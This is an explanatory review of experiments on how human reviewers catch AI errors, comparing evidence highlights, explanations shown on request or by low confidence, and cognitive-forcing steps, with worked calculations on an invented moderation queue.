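The strongest evidence that marks help people catch errors comes from a factory. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments. In one, 48 Siemens workers inspected 200 pictures of circuit boards. In the other, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Everyone saw an AI score for each image, and a randomly chosen group in each experiment also saw a heatmap colouring the areas that most affected the score.

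| | Score only | Score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards: wrong outputs overridden | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Circuit boards: right outputs overridden | 6.5% | 1.4% |
| Circuit boards: time per image | 5.0 s | 4.9 s |
| X-rays: wrong outputs overridden | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| X-rays: right outputs overridden | 27.6% | 17.9% |
| X-rays: time per image | 10.7 s | 10.3 s |

The factory workers caught more errors and rejected fewer correct outputs without slowing down. Based on its reported accuracy, the AI was wrong on about 5 of the 200 boards (2.5%), which is closer to the error rate in a real review queue than the rates in most of the earlier experiments.

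Radiologists also performed better overall with the heatmap, but only because they rejected fewer correct AI outputs. In a hypothetical queue of 1,000 X-rays with 50 AI errors, the measured rates would mean that the heatmap cut wrongly rejected outputs from 262 to 170 but raised missed errors from 21 to 25. The increase in missed errors is uncertain because the AI was wrong on only about five X-rays in the study, and the difference averages a third of an X-ray per radiologist. The factory results may differ because a worker can see whether a component is missing at the marked spot, while a faint shadow on a lung stays ambiguous even when marked.

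Other medical results are also less encouraging than the factory result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Seeing the AI's prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the areas the prediction was based on raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain.

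Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, tested whether such marks would expose a biased AI. Clinicians in 13 American states judged written cases with AI predictions, some with explanations. Accuracy was 4.4% above baseline with an ordinary AI and its explanations. With a systematically biased AI, it fell by 11.3%, and explanations did not reduce the harm. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the marks clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

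This is hard to reconcile with the idea that marks make errors easy to see. One possible explanation is that a coloured patch shows which area the AI used but not what it concluded from that area. A clinician may see colour over the ribs and assume the AI was assessing the lung behind them. A label such as "low bone density" would give the clinician a claim to reject, much as the labels in the Snapchat experiment identified what each phrase was supposed to be.

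### Wrong marks and errors outside them

Marking the evidence for an AI output can make reviewers quicker to accept it, whether the output is right or wrong. In a 2022 experiment, 220 physicians each read eight chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw a box around the region that supported the advice, and others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis. When the advice was right, physicians who saw boxes were correct 93% of the time, compared with 85% for those who saw the typical X-ray. When it was wrong, the figures were 24% and 26%, too close to show a difference. Physicians who saw boxes spent about four seconds less on the advice, whether it was right or wrong. No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether a box supporting wrong advice is worse than no box.

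Reviewers can stop too early even when a mark is correct. One of the Codex programs added an extra zero to every answer, and the likely-edit highlight covered only that zero. Deleting it made the program pass all the tests but left a rarer fault. Three of the nine programmers with this highlight left the fault in, as did two of the eleven with no highlights. The three finished after 6.8 minutes on average, and the two after 7.5. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but the risk is plausible because fixing the marked error feels like finishing the job.

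Reviewers may also pay less attention to the unmarked parts of an item. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers carried out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted faults. In some reviews, they started with ChatGPT's comments on the code, which covered 42% of the faults on average. Their finished reviews typically covered 50%, the same as reviews written without AI. The developers had found few faults that ChatGPT missed. Comments in these AI-assisted reviews covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 in the unaided reviews.

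In some reviews, developers started with comments that covered every planted fault and that they believed an AI had written. Their finished reviews usually included all the faults, so the share of faults caught depended heavily on how many the comments covered. Neither kind of AI-assisted review saved time. Unaided reviews averaged 42 minutes and the two AI-assisted kinds averaged 56 and 57, but the times varied too much to establish a reliable difference. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after the developer has finished a manual review, which may catch more faults but would not save time.

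The highlighting experiment gives some evidence that highlighting likely edits did not make programmers neglect the rest of the code. Programmers with highlights changed 13% of the unhighlighted tokens, and a rough calculation from the published averages suggests that programmers without highlights changed about the same share of those tokens. The published figure for programmers without highlights is higher, at 21%, because it covers all tokens, including those most in need of editing. The result is only partly reassuring for moderation, because these programmers could run tests to see whether their code still failed, while a moderator has no such warning that something outside the tags matters.

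Omissions are harder still to mark, because the missing information isn't in the item. In the football case, the match fixtures are in the account's other posts. Tags on the target and the threat would be accurate, but could make the removal look better supported than it is. The Snapchat experiment included a related error, planted in the tags for a post that quoted an insult about women and answered it with "Shut up". The correct tags marked the reply as disagreement, but the altered version left out that tag, so the remaining tags made the post look hateful. A moderator could still catch that mistake by reading the whole post, but wouldn't find the fixtures by rereading the football post.

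A fixed set of labels, shown even when empty, may help reviewers notice some omissions. For the football post, the screen could show "Target: Harbour Lane", "Threat: burn you to the ground" and "Account history: not checked". The last label adds only four words, but it works only for gaps the designer anticipated, and none of these experiments tested it.

### Which items suit marks

Marking the evidence is useful when the AI claims that something is present and a reviewer can check the claim by looking at one or two places. It is much less useful when the verdict depends on the whole item or on information outside it.

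| Item | Useful mark | What the reviewer may still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reported post | Tagged target and threat | Irony, quotation or account history |
| Circuit board | Coloured area around a suspected defect | A defect the AI didn't detect |
| Invoice | The two lines that conflict | A discount that should be there |
| Code change | Lines likely to need editing | A check that nobody wrote |
| Drafted clinical note | Each claim beside its source line | A symptom the draft left out |

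If the clinical note displays the linked source line beside the claim, the physician can compare them at a glance. Showing the line only after a click adds a step to every check.

Marking the evidence is especially difficult for an output such as "no lesion" or "keep this post", because the AI found nothing to mark. Tags therefore suit a queue of posts that the AI recommends removing better than one it recommends keeping. In the X-ray experiment, the AI missed two of the seven images with lesions. Radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions both with and without the heatmap, so any benefit from the heatmap was not in finding more lesions.

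Marking the evidence only partly helps reviewers check a verdict that combines many findings. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* studied explanations for cancer staging, which classifies how far a cancer has spread. One type let radiologists check individual lesions but not the logic used to derive a stage from them. Another followed clinical reasoning more closely and gained the most trust, but required more mental effort.

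## Showing detail on request or only for doubtful items

A screen that explains every verdict makes reviewers spend most of their reading time on items the AI got right. One alternative is detail on request, where further explanation appears only when the reviewer clicks or hovers. Another is triggered detail, which the system shows automatically on selected items, usually those where its confidence is low. Some hospital software grades its medication alerts in a similar way. For the football post, detail on request would put a "Why?" button beside the verdict. Triggered detail would show the 170 words of reasoning only if the system had low confidence that the post was a threat.

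### From hidden menus to hidden explanations

Early office computers such as the Xerox Star hid advanced controls until people wanted them, so beginners made fewer mistakes. Designers call this progressive disclosure. In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) proposed it for AI explanations after two studies of the E-meter, a program that rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was, with an average error of about 16 points out of 100.

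In the first study, 74 people used each of two versions to write about an emotional experience. One showed only an overall gauge, and the other also coloured each word by its effect on the rating. Before trying them, people expected the version with coloured words to be slightly more accurate. Afterwards, their preferences were evenly split. Thirteen people complained that the colours were distracting, although workload questionnaire scores did not differ between the versions.

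The colours also exposed the program's mistakes. One participant considered "isolated" the most negative word in their text and could not overlook the program marking it as unimportant. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the plain gauge thought it took the whole context into account, but both versions used the same model, which looked only at single words. Hiding the detail had made the program seem more capable than it was. That may please users of a mood tracker, but a reviewer needs to see mistakes like the one about "isolated" to make an informed override.

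Detail can also raise false alarms. In the second study, with 12 students, several objected that the program treated "I" as slightly negative, although research links frequent use of "I" to low mood. Half of the students saw the coloured words only after finishing their writing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" One of them then tried to press it again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

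That request led Springer and Whittaker to suggest a button that reveals more detail with each press. The first press would show a one-sentence explanation, the next the few most influential words, and later ones the remaining words and details of the model. They didn't test this sequence. Their studies measured preferences, trust and understanding, so the results don't show whether layers of detail help people catch errors.

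### How often people ask for more

The best records of people asking for explanations come from a tutoring program that teaches a computer-science algorithm. When the program gave a hint, students could press a button to find out why they had received it. Conati, Barral and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Personalized XAI*, showed 30 students how to use the button and let them decide whether to press it. Twenty-four pressed it at least once, on average for about three-quarters of their hints. The average across all 30 students was about 60%. The six who never pressed it said that the hint was already clear enough or that they hadn't wanted one.

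Few students read far into the six-page explanation. Two pages accounted for about two-thirds of all page views, and nobody opened the page furthest down. Students looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, ranging from less than a second to 140 seconds, and those who enjoy effortful thinking spent longer.

These opening rates are probably far higher than they would be in a review queue. The students received an average of 2.6 hints in a session of more than two hours, so each hint stood out. A moderator may get that many posts in a minute.

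Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024) reported a later study of the same program in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*. They recruited only students who scored low on enjoyment of effortful thinking and on conscientiousness. Seven of the 16 students who had the original button pressed it. Of the other nine, four saw no need for an explanation, three hadn't noticed the button and two didn't want to be distracted. A more prominent button might have reached the three who missed it, but not the other six.

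For another 20 students, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. Fourteen of them opened more pages, compared with three of the 16 who had to press a button to see the explanation. The students who saw the first page automatically spent an average of 34 seconds per hint looking at explanations, compared with 7 seconds for those with the button. They also learned more, closing about 70% of the gap between their first test score and full marks, compared with 20%. But the students' task did not involve catching a wrong AI output, and the two students with the button who read the most learned very little.

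Attention also wore off quickly. All but one of the students looked at the first page for at least five seconds when it first opened, but from the fourth time onwards they spent between 0.8 and 5 seconds on it. Students who closed the explanation within 27 seconds saw a box promoting its value and asking whether they really wanted to leave. Seven of the ten students who saw this box dismissed it. Opening an explanation automatically gets people to look at it, at least for the first few items, but urging them to keep reading mostly doesn't work.

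People open links to outside sources less often than the tutoring students opened explanations. According to Warren and colleagues, people in the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) who saw an AI answer with sources clicked at least one 22–28% of the time. They also cite a click rate of about 7% for answers to health questions, where a mistake could be serious.

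Warren and colleagues put the source documents in the task window of their fact-checking experiment, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Only three people never opened any. Participants probably opened the documents so often largely because they didn't have to leave the page, but the generous time limit and the references to the documents in the written explanations may also have prompted them to look.

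Sources reduced overreliance in the 2025 experiment even though most people didn't click on them. The researchers had chosen the sources for their quality, and Warren and colleagues suggest that people may have responded more to the sources' credibility than to their contents. A respectable-looking link beside a wrong output might just as easily reassure a reviewer who doesn't open it.

### Why a confident reviewer doesn't ask

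Requesting detail takes an extra step. Hovering is a little quicker than clicking, but the reviewer still has to move the pointer and wait for the text. The effort is small, but a reviewer who already agrees with the AI has no reason to make it. The moderator who thinks the football post looks like a threat won't press "Why?" and so won't find the match fixtures. Springer and Whittaker noticed something similar in their interviews, where people held simple theories of how the gauge worked and examined them only when something on the screen didn't fit.

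In the invented example from earlier, a queue of 1,000 items contains 50 errors. The AI's output surprises the reviewer on one item in six, and those items contain 33 of the errors. Suppose a click takes 1 second, reading the full text takes 14 seconds, and the reviewer catches 60% of errors with the text and 20% without it. A reviewer who opens the text on every surprising item spends 8,500 seconds on the queue and catches about 23 errors, compared with 6,000 seconds and 10 errors with the verdict alone. A reviewer who opens the text on only half of the surprising items catches about 17.

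A specific button label, such as "Account history: match fixtures", might make the moderator more curious about the detail than "Why?" would. But that label already works as a short cue, so the moderator could override the removal without pressing the button.

### Giving doubtful items more time

With triggered detail, the decision to show more no longer depends on the reviewer's doubts. The most developed model of this approach, in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), addresses how to divide limited reviewing time among items, rather than how much text to show. One of the paper's examples is a corporate fraud team with more flagged invoices than it can study properly.

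They start from anchoring, the tendency to begin with a suggested answer and not move far enough away from it. In their model, a reviewer choosing between two verdicts combines three things, expressed here as odds in favour of keeping a post:

odds of keeping = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI output)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A rational reviewer has exponents of 1, and an anchored reviewer has an exponent on the AI output, β, above 1. Suppose the evidence in a post favours keeping it by 3 to 1, the AI output favours removing it by 2 to 1, and the reviewer has no prior leaning. For a rational reviewer, the odds in favour of keeping the post are 3 × 1/2 = 1.5, so the reviewer keeps it. With a β of 2, the odds are 3 × (1/2)² = 0.75, so the reviewer removes it.

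Their first experiment tested whether more time weakens the anchor. After some training, 47 people predicted whether students would pass a course, with the AI's prediction on the screen. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each case and couldn't move on early. The researchers told them the AI was 85% accurate, but had reversed a correct prediction in 8 of the 36 cases. People rejected these reversed predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% of the time with 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time, regardless of how long they had.

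The effect of time was statistically clear but imprecise, between 0.1 and 1.8 percentage points per second. The reversed predictions may also have been easier to catch than natural errors, since the model had originally reached the right answer from the facts on the screen.

Rastogi and colleagues then divide items into two bands by the AI's confidence. They assume that extra time never lowers the reviewer's accuracy on low-confidence items and never raises it on high-confidence items. The reasoning is that people with more time disagree with the AI more, which helps where it is often wrong and hurts where it is nearly always right. The resulting policy gives every high-confidence item the minimum time and shares what is left among the low-confidence items:

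time per low-confidence item = (average time per item − share of high-confidence items × minimum time) / share of low-confidence items

In a hypothetical queue of 900 high-confidence and 100 low-confidence items, reviewers who average 9 seconds per item and spend the minimum of 6 seconds on each high-confidence item have (9 − 0.9 × 6) / 0.1 = 36 seconds for each low-confidence item.

This is the best policy. Giving every item 9 seconds would take 27 seconds from each low-confidence item and add 3 to each high-confidence one, and by assumption neither change can improve accuracy. Assigning the 36-second slots at random can't improve it either, because some would go to high-confidence items while some low-confidence items got only 6 seconds.

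The assumption about high-confidence items is doubtful. In the first experiment, extra time didn't make people disagree more with the ordinary predictions, and a few more seconds on a confident output might well expose an occasional error. But the case for moving time towards doubtful items needs only the weaker assumption that a second spent on them catches more errors than a second spent on confident items. Rastogi and colleagues advise keeping the minimum time above zero, in case the AI's confidence is badly calibrated.

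Their second experiment tried the policy on 479 people, with 40 cases each. The AI had seven facts about each student and the participants had ten, so they could sometimes know better. The AI alone was right 60% of the time.

| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 17.5 seconds for every case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
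| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds at low confidence and 10 at high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with "low" or "high" confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

Overall accuracy was about the same under every policy. Varying the time alone made almost no difference, even on the low-confidence errors it was meant to expose. People caught more of those errors when the screen also showed the confidence level, but only about 10 of each person's 40 cases were of this kind, so each person caught less than one extra error on average. No group saw the confidence level without the varied timing, so the label alone may explain the gain. People without AI did far better on these cases than any group with it, so the policy recovered only a small part of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong answers.

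The unexplained timing may have done some harm. On high-confidence cases, the group whose time varied with confidence agreed with the AI 84% of the time, compared with 88% in the groups with constant or random timing. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that people who got long slots only for poor predictions came to think the AI was worse than it was. Showing the confidence level reduced this effect, so a screen that opens extra detail should probably show the reason, which takes only a word or two. Fixed time slots also force reviewers to wait, whereas extra text lets them move on once they have seen enough.

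### Four displays on a smartwatch

Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, tested triggered detail directly, using a simulated smartwatch on a computer screen. The 44 participants watched 30-second videos filmed from the wearer's point of view. After each one, an AI assistant suggested something to do next on a device, such as opening a running playlist, and they accepted or dismissed it. Everyone judged ten suggestions with each of four displays:

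- no explanation
- a paragraph of running text, which people could scroll through
- a structured explanation with icons for the goal, activity, object and location
- the same structured explanation, open only when confidence was low and otherwise hidden behind a toggle

Half of the suggestions had low confidence. The researchers calculated confidence by combining the model's stated confidence with the agreement among repeated answers. On 27 videos, this measure correlated at 0.56 with human ratings of how likely the suggestions were to be right. Stated confidence alone had no clear relationship with those ratings.

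The table compares each display with no explanation. The paper gives no unit for the differences in time, but they are presumably seconds.

| Compared with no explanation | Running text | Structured, always open | Structured, open at low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to accept or dismiss | +4.6 s | +1.9 s | +2.7 s |
| Share of suggestions accepted | no clear difference | +7 points | no clear difference |
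| Satisfaction with suggestions (1 to 7) | +0.5 | +0.7 | no clear difference |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | +0.4 | +0.5 | no clear difference |

The structured explanation added less than half as much time as the running text, and people found it easier to read. But they were somewhat less satisfied with it as an explanation, and 23 of the 44 had trouble with the icons or the logic connecting them.

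Wang and colleagues didn't score people's decisions as right or wrong, so the extra seven points of acceptance could be good suggestions that people would otherwise have missed or bad ones that they should have dismissed. Some suggestions were bad, since the human raters had given low-confidence ones a typical score of only 3 to 3.5 out of 7 for likely correctness. Wang and colleagues think the icons may have left people less time to overthink, and they warn that the added trust may be superficial.

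The display that opened only at low confidence had less to read than the one that was always open, yet people took about 0.8 seconds longer with it. Wang and colleagues don't report whether that difference could be due to chance. The two displays were identical for low-confidence suggestions, so any real delay must have come from the confident ones and would average about 1.6 seconds there. People apparently spent that time deciding whether to use the toggle, or using it. In interviews, 30 of the 44 participants disliked the extra effort, and one called the button "an unnecessary step". Yet 28 wanted more control over the length of explanations, which means many people liked having the option even though using it annoyed them.

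This doesn't rule out showing detail on request in a review queue. Wang and colleagues point out that laboratory participants may be unusually curious about what a toggle hides, and each participant saw only five suggestions with a hidden explanation. A moderator reviewing 900 items on which the AI is confident would probably stop noticing the toggle, which would remove the delay but also most of the toggle's usefulness.

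### What triggered detail saves in a queue

Triggered detail should save more time when few items are doubtful. The next table uses the earlier invented queue, which has 18 errors among 900 high-confidence items and 32 among 100 low-confidence ones. The times and catch rates come from the earlier comparison of displays (6 seconds and 20% for the verdict alone, 9 seconds and 50% for a short cue, 20 seconds and 60% for the full text). Catch rates are the same in both confidence bands, and the reviewer reads everything that opens. The last column adds 300 seconds for each missed error.

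| Invented queue of 1,000 items | Review time | Errors caught | Review time plus cost of missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 6,000 s | 10 | 5 h 00 min |
| Short cue on every item | 9,000 s | 25 | 4 h 35 min |
| Full text on the 100 low-confidence items | 7,400 s | 23 | 4 h 19 min |
| Short cue on the 100 low-confidence items | 6,300 s | 20 | 4 h 17 min |
| Short cue on 900 items, full text on 100 | 10,100 s | 28 | 4 h 37 min |

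Reviewers who see the full text only on doubtful items catch nearly as many errors as those who see a short cue on every item, and they take 27 minutes less. Compared with showing only the verdict, this adds about 110 seconds of reading for each additional error caught, while showing the full text on all 1,000 items would add 700.

A short cue on the doubtful items does about as well as the full text when review time and missed errors are counted together. Replacing the cue with the full text takes 1,100 more seconds and catches about three more errors, or roughly 340 seconds per error. On these figures, the full text is worth opening only if catching one more error is worth more than that time.

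The figures depend on reviewers reading the text every time it opens. The tutoring students' attention had faded by the fourth explanation, and this reviewer would see 100 in a queue. If the reviewer read only half, the number of errors caught would fall from 23 to about 16.

### Errors that trigger nothing

If the text opens only on doubtful items, it stays closed on errors the AI makes with high confidence. In the invented queue, the reviewer catches about 4 of the 18 high-confidence errors under this design, compared with 9 when every item has a short cue. Even 4 may be too high, because cases where the AI is confidently wrong may often mislead people too. In the second experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, people working without AI were right on 62% of the cases where the AI was wrong with low confidence, but on only 30% of those where it was wrong with high confidence.

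Once reviewers learn that the system shows its reasoning only for doubtful items, they may also take a verdict without reasoning as a sign that there is nothing to check. Suppose the platform shows reasoning only below 80% confidence. The football post, at 82%, would appear without the sentence about match fixtures, even though reviewers need that sentence to judge this kind of post.

The evidence for this effect is indirect. Users of the E-meter thought the plainer version had abilities it lacked, and one chatbot user interviewed about confidence took a high figure to mean that the AI had already double-checked. But people whose allotted time varied with the AI's confidence, without being told why, became slightly more suspicious of its confident predictions. Neither the smartwatch study nor the time-allocation experiments tested whether people check less when an expected explanation doesn't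 appear.

If a bare verdict halved the catch rate on high-confidence items, the reviewer of the invented queue would miss only about two more errors while the confidence signal worked. The larger danger is that the signal stops working, as in the earlier example, where 45 of the 50 errors were in the high-confidence band. A reviewer who saw full text only on the low-confidence items would then catch 12 errors, or about 8 if bare verdicts also looked like approval. With a short cue on every item, the reviewer would still catch 25, because the cue doesn't depend on the signal.

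The combined design in the last row of the table keeps that protection. It shows a short cue on every item and automatically opens the full text on doubtful ones. It takes almost the same total time as the cue alone, and reviewers catch about three more errors while the signal works. It also gives the moderator a chance of judging the football post correctly, provided that the cue on a confident item mentions the fixtures and doesn't just repeat the threat.

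## What extra steps buy and what they cost

The screens described so far all let a reviewer accept without thinking. Cognitive forcing makes the reviewer think first, usually by adding an interaction step. Reviewers with busy queues rarely have time for such a step on every item. But the experiments on cognitive forcing are useful even to a designer who wants no extra steps, because they show how many more errors people catch when they have to think before accepting.

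Researchers have tried four main variants, shown here on the football post.

| Variant | What the moderator does | Added interaction step |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer first | Chooses keep or remove, then sees the AI's verdict and can change the answer | A second decision |
| Forced wait | Studies the post for 30 seconds until the verdict appears | A delay |
| Answer on request | Presses a button to see the verdict | A click |
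| Explanation without a recommendation | Reads "names a target and a date; account mostly posts match fixtures" and decides | None |

Unlike detail on request, answer on request hides the AI's verdict until the reviewer asks for it. Many of the experiments described earlier also delayed the verdict, by asking people for their own answer first. If that makes people more careful, those experiments underestimate overreliance in a queue that shows the AI output immediately.

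### Replacing ingredients in a meal

The best-known comparison, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), analysed the answers of 199 people who were shown pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation at once, while others first had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or press a button.

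| Finding the main source of carbohydrates | No AI | AI shown at once | AI behind a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, meals the AI got wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The steps cut overreliance by a quarter, but people without AI still did far better on the meals the AI got wrong. Accuracy over all meals hardly changed, apparently because the steps made people more sceptical of good suggestions as well as bad ones. By a rough calculation from these averages, people's accuracy on the meals the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable difference between the three steps, so a click may work as well as a 30-second wait, which would add more than eight hours to a queue of 1,000 items.

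In the study, people did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. This correlation is most of the evidence for the conclusion the study is often cited for, that people dislike the designs that work best. On average, they rated the designs with an extra step as more complex but were only slightly less willing to use them (3.62 out of 5, against 3.78), a difference that could be due to chance.

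People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from the steps. On the meals the AI got wrong, they chose both the right ingredient and the best replacement 2% of the time without a step and 11% with one. Everyone else went from 3% to 6%, which was not a reliable gain. Both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier part of the task, finding the main source of carbohydrates. The first group liked the steps less than the plain design, while the others showed no clear preference.

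### Logic puzzles against the clock

Reviewers with a queue are under time pressure, which the meal experiment didn't include. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) added it to a logic puzzle about sick aliens. People had to work out the best medicine for each alien from its list of symptoms and its own set of rules. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but weaker one 20% and a wrong one 20%. It also named an intermediate symptom that led to its choice, which people could check against the rules.

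One group saw the AI output with the puzzle, and another gave their own answer before seeing it. A third group got a random mix of these two formats and puzzles without AI, and a fourth had no AI. To add time pressure, a countdown gave people 60 seconds per puzzle, plus 20 seconds to revise a first answer. The countdown turned red at zero, but people could continue.

In the first experiment, 159 people worked through four five-minute blocks, alternately with and without the timers. In the second, 316 new people worked for 20 minutes, either with timers throughout or without any. Choosing a weaker medicine earned half marks for accuracy, and following the AI's recommendation of one counted as overreliance.

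| | Accuracy, no timer | Seconds | Overreliance | Accuracy, timer | Seconds | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **159 people** | | | | | | |
| No AI | 58% | 63 | – | 59% | 41 | – |
| AI output at once | 74% | 48 | 51% | 72% | 39 | 56% |
| Own answer first | 75% | 65 | 37% | 75% | 56 | 42% |
| Mixture | 70% | 61 | 59% | 65% | 44 | 65% |
| **316 people** | | | | | | |
| No AI | 66% | 86 | – | 51% | 44 | – |
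| AI output at once | 77% | 76 | 41% | 74% | 41 | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 79 | 36% | 76% | 55 | 44% |
| Mixture | 73% | 76 | 50% | 73% | 54 | 44% |

In the first experiment, people who had worked with the timer kept up their faster pace after it was removed, which made the comparison less clear. The second experiment avoided this problem. Without a timer, the three groups with AI didn't differ reliably in accuracy, speed or overreliance. With a timer, people who saw the AI output at once were about as accurate as those who answered first and 14 seconds faster, but they followed poor advice 59% of the time, compared with 44%.

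Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the AI output immediately balances accuracy and time better under pressure. A platform that worries more about missing threats than wrongly removing posts might still prefer to spend the 14 seconds.

People also differed in ways the averages don't show. Swaroop and colleagues split participants in half by how much they overrelied on the AI. With a timer, the half that overrelied less scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other half did no better than the AI. Part of this follows from how the halves were formed, since people who copy fewer poor answers tend to score higher. But the pattern mostly persisted when the researchers split participants by their overreliance in the first ten minutes and compared their accuracy in the last ten.

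Within the mixture group, under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI output raised the overreliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The others were about as accurate either way, and faster when they saw the AI output immediately. This analysis was exploratory, with only about two dozen people in each half of the group. If the result replicates, an employer could require a first answer only from reviewers who overrely on the AI. Personality questionnaires didn't reliably identify them, so the employer would have to use their record on items with known answers.

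### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Answering first may also not help people keep a correct answer when the AI contradicts them. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it worse in steps. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

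Half of the physicians saw the AI's verdict before they heard each recording. The other half listened and answered before seeing the verdict, then could listen again and change their answer. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the group that answered first, the first answers did not become measurably less accurate, so the AI's verdicts were leading people to change correct answers.

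In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, and those who saw the AI's verdict first were right 65% of the time. Every AI verdict in that block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so these figures are also the rates at which physicians caught the AI's errors. The two groups' accuracy changed differently over the four blocks (p = 0.037), but they did equally well overall. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the gap in the last block, taken alone, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.09). The trial is therefore better evidence that answering first didn't help than that it did harm.

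Falling confidence may explain why the physicians gave way. In the group that answered first, confidence in those first answers fell from block to block, and faster than trust in the AI, although the answers stayed as accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians who kept disagreeing with a supposedly excellent system doubted themselves. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes. In Cohen and colleagues' study of visual puzzles, each extra point of confidence in a first answer, on a five-point scale, cut the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42%.

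Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke (2025), in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, object to answering first on other grounds. They argue, without an experiment, that people become anchored in their own answer and must still reason backwards from an AI output they had no part in producing. The physicians had the opposite problem, abandoning right answers, but the argument does point to a limit of answering first, which gives the reviewer no new facts for settling a disagreement.

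Schlicker and colleagues list several limits of their study. The physicians worked in a quiet room with no patient, no other clinical information and no competing tasks. The AI's reliability fell quickly and always in the same order. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction, so they can't separate the effect of the mismatch from that of the wrong verdicts. They give no review times, though they note that answering first takes longer and may help physicians keep their diagnostic skills.

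### When a step earns its time

The earlier rule for when reading is worth the time also applies to extra steps if we replace the reading time with the time the step takes. In the timed puzzles, answering first reduced overreliance by 15 percentage points. Suppose it also raises the catch rate by 15 points in the invented queue, where a missed error adds 300 seconds of later work.

| Invented cost of the step | Error rate above which it pays |
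|---|---|
| 2 seconds (a click) | 4% |
| 14 seconds (the difference in the timed puzzles) | 31% |
| 30 seconds (a forced wait) | 67% |

With 50 errors in 1,000 items, adding a 14-second step to every item would take almost four hours and catch seven or eight errors that reviewers would otherwise miss. That would be worthwhile only if each missed error did as much harm as losing at least 31 minutes. Adding the step only to the 100 low-confidence items, 32 of which are wrong, would take 23 minutes and catch about five such errors, just enough to justify the time.

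Even these figures overstate the step's benefit, because they leave out underreliance. If the step also led reviewers to reject an extra 5% of correct outputs, as the meal results suggest it might, using it on every item would mean wrongly rejecting about 48 correct outputs to catch those seven or eight errors. Using it only on low-confidence items would mean wrongly rejecting three or four to catch about five. A step therefore makes sense where errors are common or very harmful, but not on every item in a queue the AI mostly gets right.

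Using a step selectively may make people follow poor advice more often when the step is skipped. In the untimed puzzles, the mixture group followed poor advice shown at once more often than people who always saw advice at once, possibly because advice seems more valuable when it is sometimes missing. The effect did not appear under time pressure, so it may matter little in a busy queue.

Reviewers could also answer first and see the AI's verdict only when it differs from theirs. In the earlier invented example, they would disagree with the AI on 167 of 1,000 items, including 33 of the AI's 50 errors, and only those 167 would need a second decision. But the AI would be right in 134 of the disagreements, so reviewers would learn to defer to it, as the physicians did. They would also have to judge every item unaided, and would never be prompted to reconsider the 17 items that both they and the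 AI got wrong, such as the football post.

### Evidence without a verdict

Giving an explanation without a recommendation makes people think without requiring an extra click. In Gajos and Mamykina (2022), *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, people decided which of two meals contained more of a nutrient. Some saw only a relevant fact, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", and had to work out the answer. They achieved 42% of the possible improvement over an earlier question on the same fact, compared with about 15% for people without AI.

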